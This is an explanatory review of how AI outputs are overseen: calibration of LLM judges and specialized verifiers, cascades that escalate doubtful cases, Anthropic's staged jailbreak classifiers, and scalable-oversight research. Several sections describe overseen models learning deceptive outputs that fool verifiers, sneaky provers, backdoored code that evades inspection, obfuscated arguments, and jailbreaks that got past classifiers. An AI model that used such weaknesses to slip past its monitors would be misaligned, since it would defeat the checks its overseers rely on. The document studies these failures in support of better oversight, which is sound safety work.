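*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) compared how five older and five newer general judges assessed whether a text was faithful to its source, using 2,700 cases. With a standard request for a confidence score, both groups had an average calibration error of 0.11. GPT-5.4 was less well calibrated (0.127) than GPT-4o (0.080).

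Hsiao then added a warning to the prompt, beginning "You have been consistently overconfident", and asked the judge to argue for both verdicts before choosing one. GPT-5.4's error fell to 0.091 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.091 to 0.033. Nearly all the improvement came from the warning. Together, the two changes lowered the older models' balanced accuracy by 1.8 points on average and raised the newer models' by 0.7. So the newer models could follow the instructions without becoming less accurate, though they weren't better calibrated to begin with.

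A warning of this kind lowers a judge's confidence whether or not the judge is overconfident on the cases at hand, so it might make the judge too cautious on easy cases. Some models also still have a good deal of error after the warning. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error fell only from 0.131 to 0.112.

Hsiao compared stated confidence with scores based on token probabilities for four GPT models, using a separate set of summaries rated by experts. Stated confidence agreed with the experts more closely in each new generation, while the token-probability scores fluctuated. With the GPT-5 models, stated confidence held up better on the more subjective questions, reversing the earlier pattern.

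### The same 27-billion-parameter backbone, read in two ways

Most of these tests use fixed sets of answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor instead measured calibration while the overseen model was training and its answers were changing. Both work at FuturixAI, which makes FxAI-DM, the overseer they favor.

FxAI-DM is based on the general model Qwen3.8-27B. Given a math problem, a response and the question of whether the final answer is correct, it outputs probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" without writing any text. FuturixAI trained it to make many kinds of decisions, not specifically to judge answers. The other overseer was the ordinary Qwen3.8-27B, given the same prompt, with its token probabilities for the two options used as its confidence.

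Agnihotri and Kapoor asked both overseers each question with the options in both orders, averaged the results, and then applied Platt scaling fitted on 1,024 labeled math answers from four other models. The general judge needed a much larger correction. Its fit lowers a probability of 0.90 to 0.69, while FxAI-DM's lowers it to 0.85.

Each overseer then supplied the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B on math problems for 100 steps, without seeing the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked all 25,600 answers from each run against the key, but didn't use the results in training.

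| | FxAI-DM | Qwen3.8-27B token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error during training | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score during training | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC during training | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Trained model's accuracy on new problems | 76.8% | 75.5% |

FxAI-DM's calibration error was about half as large as the general judge's. Both overseers' average scores stayed below the true accuracy throughout training, by 0.04 to 0.06 for FxAI-DM and 0.09 to 0.13 for the general judge. Neither this gap nor the answers showed any sign that the model had learned to exploit FxAI-DM. But the run lasted only 100 steps, and in the Meta and Yale experiment the deceptive outputs took hold only after 700 steps or more.

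Better calibration didn't clearly produce a better model. Training with the answer key raised the model from 72.2% to 76.9%, almost the same result as training with FxAI-DM. The 1.3-point difference between the two overseers is within the noise of a single run. The lack of a clear gain isn't surprising, because GRPO subtracts the average score of each group of answers, so an overseer that scores every answer 0.1 too low gives the same training signal as a perfectly calibrated one. Calibration matters more when a score has to mean the same thing on every prompt, such as when a developer sets a threshold for blocking.

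The two overseers also differ in more than their readout. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted new readouts to both models' internal states, using the same labels. On single answers, this improved the ordinary Qwen model's Brier score from 0.217 to 0.198, while FxAI-DM reached 0.177. If FuturixAI had trained only the readout, both models would have had the same internal states and their scores should have matched. The new readout closed about half of the gap, so the rest probably comes from changes that decision training made inside the model.

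### Against specialized verifiers

Agnihotri and Kapoor also compared both 27-billion-parameter overseers with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model. Each got 100 labels for recalibration. These are the Brier scores, which are comparable only within a row:

| Test | Skywork 8B | Qwen3.8-27B | FxAI-DM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a single answer correct? | 0.217 | 0.222 | 0.184 |
| JudgeBench | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.297 |
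| RM-Bench | 0.079 | 0.219 | 0.160 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.153 | 0.215 | 0.214 |

FxAI-DM did best on the first two tests, which are about correctness, and Skywork did best on the other two, where the format is closest to its training data. Skywork, the small reward model, also beat the ordinary general judge on all four tests, though only narrowly on the first. So a model whose raw scores aren't probabilities can, after a little recalibration, give better probabilities than a general judge more than three times its size.

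The other specialized verifier was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a smaller version of the process reward model that Pandit and colleagues tested. The task was to find the first wrong step in 3,400 math solutions labeled by people. FxAI-DM was not trained on step labels, but its F1 score averaged 0.772, compared with 0.722 for the process reward model and 0.682 for the ordinary Qwen judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that the 72-billion-parameter version would probably have done better than the one they tested.

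Recalibrating the step probabilities with 100 labeled solutions almost eliminated the differences in calibration between the three overseers. Without any labels, the Qwen judge's calibration error was 0.211 and FxAI-DM's was 0.073. With the labels, all three overseers had errors between 0.011 and 0.015. Their Brier scores stayed further apart, at 0.041 for FxAI-DM, 0.051 for the process reward model and 0.058 for the Qwen judge, mostly because the overseers differed in their ability to tell right steps from wrong ones.

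### When the problems or the overseen model change

A recalibrated overseer can become miscalibrated again even if it doesn't change. Agnihotri and Kapoor repeated the training on 1,758 hard problems, which the untrained model had solved in at most three of eight attempts. FxAI-DM gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. It still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.89. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted about 65% of the correct answers and 9–10% of the wrong ones. Because so many answers were wrong, those rates imply that about four in ten accepted answers were wrong.

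Much of this could come from the change in how many answers are correct. In the labeled set used for Platt scaling, 36% were. If an overseer separates right from wrong equally well in both settings, its probabilities should change with the share of correct answers as follows, where the odds of a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{odds of a correct answer in the new setting}}{\text{odds of a correct answer in the old setting}}$$

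An answer that should get a confidence of 0.50 in the labeled set should get only 0.27 in a set where 17% of answers are correct, and 0.82 in one where 72% are correct. This would explain why the same overseer was too cautious on the full set of problems and overconfident on the hard problems.

Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about 100 labeled hard answers, but they haven't tried it. They did try something similar with code, where 100 labels reduced FxAI-DM's calibration error to 0.090, from 0.142 after Platt scaling on math. The remaining error may reflect the limits of judging a program without running it. Before any calibration, only 74% of the programs that FxAI-DM scored above 0.9 were correct.

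Recalibrating on the math labels lowered FxAI-DM's error in all four other subjects but raised the general judge's in all four. On instruction following, the general judge's error rose from 0.199 to 0.300, so recalibrating on the wrong kind of case can leave a judge with more error than not recalibrating it.

Process reward models face a similar problem whenever the overseen model changes, because a partial solution's chance of leading to the right answer depends on which model finishes it. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that these reward models consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially when a weaker model wrote the solutions or the problems were harder. Recalibrating them for the overseen model brought the average error close to zero. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, also improved calibration substantially,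 but only for process reward models that already ranked solutions reliably.

All of this needs labels from the new setting. These are easy to get for math problems with known answers but much harder to get for a new kind of misbehavior, which is where a developer most wants to know whether to trust the overseer.

### Good calibration without good judgment

A model can be well calibrated and still be nearly useless as a judge. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, October 2026) independently tested CLM-v0.1-8B, an open *contrastive decision model*. The model turns the question and each candidate answer into lists of numbers and picks the candidate whose list best matches the question's. It had no special training for these tests.

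| | CLM 8B | Qwen3-8B (general judge) | Skywork 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 54.9% | 77.8% | 97.6% |
| RewardBench 2, without Ties | 35.1% | 67.5% | 87.6% |
| JudgeBench | 47.5% | 61.1% | 76.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, 25% and 50%. CLM's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 23 to 40 percentage points, depending on the test. Temperature scaling reduced its calibration error to at most 0.062 on every test, lower than the error of most general judges in Hsiao's comparison.

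Recalibration worked by removing nearly all of the model's confidence. The fitted temperature was 20.1, which turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.56 when there are two possible answers. The model's confidence is now close to 50%, which is accurate because its verdicts are close to guesses. On three of the six tests, its confidence was no better than chance at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. When Nandakishore had it pass doubtful cases to a larger judge, it passed on at least 92% of them.

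CLM's one advantage was consistency. Swapping the order of the answers changed its choice in only 0.02% of cases, compared with 22% for Qwen3-8B. But neither consistency nor calibration made it accurate.

### Size, training or readout?

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, varied all three. They tested general models with 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters, along with versions of the same models from the J1 family, which have extra training as judges. They also fitted *probes*, simple formulas that estimate from a judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right. The probes learned from labeled comparisons on other benchmarks. These are the calibration errors on JudgeBench:

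| Judge | Stated confidence | Agreement over ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.119 |
| Llama 8B, trained as a judge | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.135 |
| Qwen 32B, general | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B, trained as a judge | 0.113 | 0.105 | 0.048 |
| Llama 70B, general | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, trained as a judge | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.074 |

The probe had the lowest error for all six judges, cutting the error of stated confidence by between 37% and 58%. Size helped less consistently. The 70-billion-parameter Llama judges stated their confidence more accurately than the 8-billion-parameter ones, but the Qwen judges with 32 billion did better than either. Training as a judge made stated confidence slightly worse in two cases and clearly worse in the third. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that high accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration.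 (Their errors are also much smaller than those Tian and colleagues found for a Llama 70B judge on JudgeBench, which is another reason to treat the earlier figures with caution.)

Probes can fail when the cases get easier. On the original RewardBench, where the judges were nearly always right, the probes underestimated their accuracy, and stated confidence was better calibrated for all six judges. Probes also didn't help every model. For gpt-oss-20b on JudgeBench, the error was about 0.13 with either method.

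A probe may improve calibration without adding information beyond what the model already expresses. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a model that predicts events had about half the calibration error of the model's stated confidence (0.044 against 0.093). But the two were equally good at ranking right predictions above wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.76.

Together, these results suggest that calibration depends mainly on how developers read out the verdict and whether they have labels from similar cases. Size and judge training matter more for accuracy, which recalibration can't provide. Specialized verifiers still have a practical advantage because developers usually run them on their own machines and can attach a probe or read every probability. Users of the leading general judges often can't. According to Hsiao, Anthropic has never provided token probabilities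 for Claude, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI provides them for GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. For those judges, stated confidence is often the only signal that takes little extra computation.

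## Can a small verifier pass its doubtful cases to a large judge?

Yes, and the main benefit is lower cost. In published tests, a cheap overseer that escalates its doubtful cases often comes within a percentage point of the large judge's accuracy. The pair is rarely much more accurate than the large judge alone, and escalation does little to correct the cheap overseer's confident mistakes.

### The steps and the arithmetic

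A basic escalation system handles each output in four steps:

1. The small verifier gives a verdict or score.
2. The system estimates how confident that verdict is, for example from the verifier's probabilities.
3. If the confidence reaches a set threshold, the verdict stands.
4. Otherwise the large judge decides, and its verdict replaces the first one.

Suppose the small verifier costs $c_S$ per case, the large judge costs $c_L$, and the system escalates a share $e$ of cases. If the error rate is $k$ on the cases it keeps and $h$ on the ones it escalates, then:

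$$\text{average cost} = c_S + e\,c_L \qquad \text{total error} = (1-e)\,k + e\,h$$

If the small verifier costs 1 unit per case, the large judge costs 50, and 20% of cases are escalated, the average cost per case is 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11, compared with 50 for sending everything to the large judge. If the verifier is wrong on 4% of the cases it keeps and the judge is wrong on 15% of the escalated ones, which tend to be harder, the total error rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 15% = 6.2%.

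If the overseen model learns to write deceptive outputs that the small verifier confidently accepts, and the error rate on kept cases rises to 20%, the total error becomes 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 15% = 19%. The system still escalates 20% of cases and costs 11, so the developer can't detect the rise in errors from either number.

### Setting the threshold

Developers can set the threshold on a calibration set, a sample of cases with known right answers. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, start with a very strict threshold and lower it step by step. At each step they count the errors among the accepted cases and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. They stop before the bound exceeds the error rate $\alpha$ that the developer will tolerate. For a threshold $\lambda$, the guarantee is:

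$$P(\text{verdict agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The calibration sample could be unusually easy by chance, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, such as 90%. More labels tighten the bound. With 5 errors in 100 accepted cases, the 90% upper bound on the error rate is about 9.1%, and with 25 errors in 500 it falls to about 6.5%.

Using the bound instead of the observed error rate makes a large difference. Jung and colleagues had three general judges of increasing cost compare pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people. Their method, which uses the bound, met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 Turbo alone, with the observed error rate, met it in 47.5%. However, their method let even the last judge abstain, so on average only 55.7% of the summary pairs got a verdict.

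In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge that is uncertain about a case first searches the web and tries again, and a person would review any case that is still uncertain. The guarantee covers any pair of thresholds fixed in advance. But developers usually try many pairs and keep the best, which makes the bound too optimistic, so the paper also reports a stricter version that corrects for this selection.

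All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends watching for drift and recalibrating when it appears. Reinforcement learning is designed to change the overseen model's outputs, so a guarantee calculated before training doesn't cover what the model writes afterwards.

### From a reward model to DeepSeek-R1

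*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pairs an 8-billion-parameter reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning judge. The researchers, at Georgia Tech and Amazon, built the reward model from Meta's Llama 3.1.

Their reward model compares two answers directly, which avoids the arbitrary constant in ordinary reward scores and makes its uncertainty easier to define. Xu and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for doubt. People may disagree about which answer is better, in which case a stronger judge may not help much. Or the pair may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case a stronger judge could help a lot. They escalate for the second reason, which they measure with:

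$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers representing the prompt and its two answers, $\Sigma$ is calculated from the training data, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. The value of $u$ is near 1 for familiar pairs and grows as a pair becomes less like the training data.

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 87.3% | 68.0% |
| Most uncertain pairs sent to R1 | 91.6% | 81.9% |
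| Same number of random pairs sent to R1 | 89.1% | 77.1% |
| R1 alone | 92.3% | 88.1% |
| Share of pairs sent | 42.5% | 44.1% |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty worked better than choosing at random on both benchmarks. On RM-Bench, sending 44% of pairs to R1 still took 53% as long as sending them all, partly because it takes longer on harder pairs.

Xu and colleagues then used the system to train an 8-billion-parameter model. On Arena-Hard, the trained model won 28.1% of comparisons when the reward model worked alone and 29.8% when R1 judged the most uncertain 18% of pairs. Sending a similar number of random pairs to R1 gave 28.5%, though these differences are small enough that they could be noise.

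### JEV and GPT-6

JEV, sold by TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) paired it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which cost 277 times as much per judgment. JEV is cheap but may not be small, since TypeSafe hasn't published its size. The researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University and received funding from the US standards agency NIST and free API credits from OpenAI.

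JEV judged each pair in both orders, and the system averaged the probabilities. For the first two tests below, Li and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.9 in advance, using 96 labeled pairs. For the other two, they chose a separate threshold for each test from 100 labeled pairs and ran the system live.

| Test | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | JEV with escalation | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
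|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE Correctness | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, other pairs | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

On the first two tests combined, the system escalated 31.5% of pairs to GPT-6 and scored 93.4%. GPT-6 alone scored 92.5%, and the system cost 41% as much. The saving was smaller than the escalation rate would suggest because the system escalated most JudgeBench pairs, and the figures imply that each of those cost nearly three times as much as a RewardBench pair.

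The lead over GPT-6 on RewardBench may come from faulty labels. A team member reviewed 29 pairs on which JEV and GPT-6 disagreed, without seeing the labels or knowing which model had given which verdict, and sided with GPT-6 on 17 and JEV on 5. It is safer to conclude that the system matches GPT-6 at a lower cost.

The savings shrink when the small verifier is weak. On the last test, the system kept GPT-6's accuracy by escalating almost every case. The rule for choosing the threshold also matters. Li and colleagues wanted to lose no more than 2 points compared with GPT-6. In their simulations, thresholds chosen using the observed loss on small samples of labeled pairs broke this limit 40–50% of the time. Using a pessimistic estimate of the loss cut this to about 5%.

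Another version used an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the first stage and escalated pairs whose two scores were close. It beat GPT-6 by 2.8 points on RewardBench but fell 6.7 points short of it on JudgeBench, even though it escalated about two-thirds of the JudgeBench pairs. A small reward model can evidently score two responses far apart and still rank them wrongly when the pair is difficult.

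### One model with a fast and a slow mode

The second judge can be the same model as the first. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that first picks answer A or B with a single token. It reasons at length only if two signals are both low. One is the gap between the probabilities of A and B, and the other falls when the model gives more probability to irrelevant tokens. The researchers, from Fudan University and the Chinese company Meituan, tested their own model and released its code.

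Across three benchmarks, the combined system averaged 84.3%, compared with 77.6% for the fast mode alone and 84.2% for slow reasoning on every case. It used 22.5% fewer tokens than slow reasoning, though the reduction ranged from 39% on RewardBench to only 6% on the harder JudgeBench. The model also scored higher than Xu and colleagues' combination of a reward model and DeepSeek-R1 on the two benchmarks they share, but it started from a newer base model.

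Wu and colleagues also report that the system kept the fast verdict in 5,687 of 14,632 cases, and that 214 of those verdicts (3.8%) were wrong. Escalating those 214 cases to slow reasoning would have corrected only 64 and left 150 wrong.

### Errors that both models share

Escalation can't correct an error that the small verifier makes confidently, because the large judge never sees the case. It also can't correct an error that the large judge would make too. The second limit is harder to get around, because a stricter threshold sends more cases to the large judge but doesn't improve its judgment of them.

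Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often such errors occur. They asked JEV and three low-priced general judges to make 5,003 judgments that people had already made, each on one requirement or quality of a text. They then took JEV's most confident errors on rating scales, 12 from each of seven datasets. The general judges gave the same wrong rating 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of the errors.

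Decider, a 27-billion-parameter model from Perplexity that works much like JEV, gave a similar result, with 86.5% repeated and 47.9% expected. Rao and Callison-Burch, both at the University of Pennsylvania, say they have no financial incentive from TypeSafe, Perplexity or their competitors.

Escalation therefore added little accuracy. When the second stage was a low-priced judge, no system that started with JEV beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even with the threshold chosen on the test data. But many systems matched the best general judge at less than half the cost.

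Some of these errors may not be real mistakes. Among texts rated by several people, the raters disagreed on 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors. The judges may also have followed the written scale while the raters followed unwritten habits.

Li and colleagues found far less overlap in the two judges' errors on JudgeBench, where each question has an objectively correct answer. GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong in a single pass. A stronger judge can often solve a math or logic problem that a weaker one can't, but it may have no such advantage when rating an essay's quality. The overlap also depends on JEV's confidence. JEV gave its verdict a probability of 1 on 2,332 items from three benchmarks, and the two judges were both right or both wrong on all but two of them. About 50 of these shared verdicts contradicted the labels, though the human review suggests that many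 of the labels were wrong.

Misleading style can make JEV confidently wrong. In pairs where the worse answer was more elaborately written, 7.9% of its verdicts with at least 0.9 confidence were wrong, compared with 1.5% where the better answer was more elaborate. Escalation still scored 89.1% on the misleading pairs, compared with 90.1% for GPT-6. But the answers did not come from a model trained to fool JEV, which would be a harder test.

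Developers can look for confident errors by sending the large judge a random sample of the cases the small verifier kept. In the earlier example, checking 2% of kept cases would raise the average cost from 11 to 11.8. Among 1,000 checked cases, about 200 would be wrong after the deception began, compared with 40 before. This check works only if the large judge recognizes the errors, and the stronger judges in the Meta and Yale experiment didn't.

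### Anthropic's staged classifiers

Anthropic uses a different kind of escalation to protect its commercial model, Claude. Its Constitutional Classifiers detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples based on a written list of what is and isn't allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with two specialized verifiers, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

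The first classifier costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. If the first classifier costs 1 unit per request, the average cost is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Anthropic reports, so making it cheaper would save the most.

Anthropic did this with a probe that estimates from Claude's activations whether an exchange is harmful. Claude computes these activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the final score combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's. People paid to find jailbreaks then attacked each system:

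| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and responses | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

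The savings are large, although some come from newer models and more efficient software. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The evidence on safety is weaker. The last three systems had between one and five serious jailbreaks each, too few to show which is safest. Experts outside the paid program also found jailbreaks that worked across many questions against the version with two classifiers.

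The probe and the larger classifier make less similar errors than two ordinary classifiers do. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and the classifier's scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated, and that combining the two stopped more attacks than either did alone. JEV and the general judges all work from the same text, while the probe uses information that isn't in the text. A probe may therefore be less likely to repeat their errors than another model that reads the output.

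### Which overseer should go first?

A second overseer can correct errors only in the cases it receives. Anthropic escalates only suspicious exchanges, so the second stage can cancel false alarms but cannot catch attacks that the first stage missed. In the version with two classifiers, the first flags about 10% of traffic and the system refuses 0.036%, so the second clears more than 99% of what it receives. To limit misses, Anthropic set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the "vast majority" of known attacks.

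Escalating only accepted outputs would remove misses but leave false alarms. An overly strict answer checker, like the one in *VerifyBench* that rejected many correct math answers, needs a second opinion on its rejections, while a lenient one needs it on its acceptances. *HydroJEV* (2026), which looks for cyberattacks and faults in water networks, treats dismissing a real problem as the most serious error. JEV can close a case only by judging it harmless, and in one version a second checker must agree.

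None of these systems starts with a general judge and ends with a specialist. If a system blocks only what both overseers flag, reversing the order changes the cost but not the errors, because the same outputs get blocked either way. If the specialist costs 1 per case, the general judge costs 50, and whichever goes first flags 10% of cases, the average cost per case is 6 with the specialist first and 50.1 with the general judge first.

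When the first overseer escalates only its doubtful cases, the second can correct errors only in those cases, so the order affects which errors remain. If the specialist goes first, the general judge can correct its errors on unfamiliar or disguised inputs. If the general judge goes first, the specialist can correct errors within its own narrow field, such as misjudging a tool call with an extra argument.

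General judges' overconfidence is a drawback when they go first. On RewardBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 53% of its errors with at least 0.9 confidence, compared with 41% for GPT-6 and 21% for JEV. On JudgeBench, the shares were 68%, 25% and 12%, respectively. A general judge that escalates only its doubtful cases would therefore fail to escalate many of its errors, and the developer would still pay to run it on every case.

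A general model makes more sense as the first stage when the specialist checks everything the general model would accept. In formal mathematics, for example, a general model can be confidently wrong many times without harm, because Lean's proof checker examines every proof the model writes.

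## How does oversight fare as the capability gap grows?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), the main attempt to measure this, found that oversight got less reliable as the capability gap grew. The study had language models play four oversight games and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher than the overseer, with intermediate models helping to bridge the gap. The estimates were about 9%, 10% and 14% for three of the games, and 52% for a fourth in which guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Specialized training might raise such rates a lot, but developers would probably have to renew the specialist's advantage for each new model it oversees.

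### What the weaker party has to do

The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the underlying problem as giving good feedback on work that the overseer could neither do nor check alone, such as a long report on public policy. Researchers have proposed several schemes to address this, each relying on a different task being easier than producing the work.

Jan Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modeling* in 2018. They assume that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. When judging is also too hard, people first train other models to help them judge. Suppose a model designs a computer chip and the user can't tell whether the design is good. The user trains one assistant to estimate how hot the chip will run and another to look for security holes, then scores the design using their reports. Someone has to oversee those assistants too, so the judging tasks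 must keep getting easier from one level to the next. Specialized verifiers fit this method well because each assistant has one narrow job.

In *iterated amplification*, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed the same year, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines the answers. Developers train the model to produce the combined answer directly, then repeat the process with the improved model. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) groups this scheme with recursive reward modeling because both break a hard evaluation problem into parts that people can supervise.

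Amplification means the person doesn't have to judge an answer they can't evaluate, but it works only if they split the question well and small errors don't accumulate. If a question has 100 parts and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, all 100 are right only 37% of the time. If a specialized verifier caught 80% of the wrong parts and the model redid them, that figure would rise to about 81%.

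*Debate*, from a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei, has two models argue for opposite answers while a weaker judge decides who wins. It assumes that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. A dishonest debater has to make a false claim somewhere, and the honest one can point to it, so the judge may only need to settle one small point. A specialized verifier could settle that point if it involves checking a calculation or whether a document contains a certain passage. If the debaters disagree about whether some evidence is relevant, a general judge seems more useful.

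*Prover–verifier games* already include a specialized verifier. In the version that Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, a small verifier learns to predict whether solutions are correct. A stronger model, the prover, learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts and, in a separate "sneaky" role, wrong solutions that fool it. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats. The verifier doesn't have to solve the problems, but it must recognize a correct solution when the prover writes it clearly. Developers also need to know the right answers during training, so the method can't directly cover questions that nobody can answer yet.

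### When neither side can find the flaw

Experiments with human debaters exposed a weakness in debate. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had pairs of people argue about the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Irving, who had hired Barnes, described the results in a 2026 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. The researchers found and fixed several ways for a dishonest debater to win, but there was one they couldn't fix. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate. The honest debater could say that something was probably wrong, but the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point it out.

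This is an *obfuscated argument*, and it breaks the assumption that lies are easier to refute than to defend. Irving thinks it could undermine amplification and every other scalable oversight method once models do work that people can't reliably check. Overman and Bayati cite theoretical work from 2025 on conditions under which debate stays sound despite such arguments, but Irving says there is still no good solution. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs before it can supply a sound training signal, along with good human input and guarantees about how thoroughly training explores.

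A specialized verifier could sometimes narrow the search for a mistake. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them wrong, and a verifier catches 80% of wrong steps and flags 5% of sound ones. It would flag about six steps on average, usually including the wrong one, and the honest debater could study those instead of all 100. But this works only if the mistake is confined to one step and is of a kind the verifier can detect.

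A test on sabotaged AI research gives weak evidence of the same advantage. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found that debate helped a lone judge little or not at all. Having many agents each look for one narrow kind of sabotage did better, although the gain was within the noise.

### An Elo model of oversight

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a contest and rate the players with Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. In each game a model gets one rating as the overseer and another as the overseen model, which tries to get past the overseer. If these ratings are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the chance that the overseer wins is:

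$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, 76% when it is 200 points ahead, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

The ratings in a game depend on general ability, $g$. For this the study uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Below some minimum ability $g_1$, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above $g_2$, it already plays as well as anyone can. Between these two plateaus, its rating rises in a straight line with slope $\alpha$:

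$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g-g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Engels and colleagues first tried this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 and 16 along the way can't lose. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings followed the predicted shape fairly well. Once a model had found the winning strategy, more general ability didn't help.

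The slopes matter as much as the starting ratings. Progress in AI favors oversight if the overseer's line is steeper, provided the overseer improves too, and favors evasion if the overseen model's line is steeper.

### The four games

The study used 14 models, from Llama 3.2 3B up to the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT in early 2025. The last column gives the estimated success rate for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of intermediate steps.

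| Game | Overseer's rating | Overseen model's rating | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

In the game Mafia, five villagers act as overseers and try to identify one hidden enemy, who eliminates a player each night. More capable models played both roles better, but their advantage was larger as villagers, so general ability helped detection more than deception.

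In Debate, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge picked one without seeing the source text. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not, perhaps because being more persuasive helps the honest and dishonest sides alike. This is encouraging for oversight, but the test used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one dataset the judges' ratings also stayed mostly flat as their capability rose. The 51.7% rate isn't comparable with the other three because a judge who flips a coin gets 50%.

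Backdoor Code had the most worrying slopes. The overseen model altered a working program so that it gave a wrong output on one secret input but still passed its normal tests. The overseer then inspected the code five times and took a majority vote. Stronger overseen models won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker models. The steep slope therefore mostly reflects programming skill, and it could flatten once every model can write a working backdoor.

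The scoring described in the paper covers only programs with backdoors, so an overseer that flagged every program would score very well, even though its false-alarm rate would make it useless to a software company.

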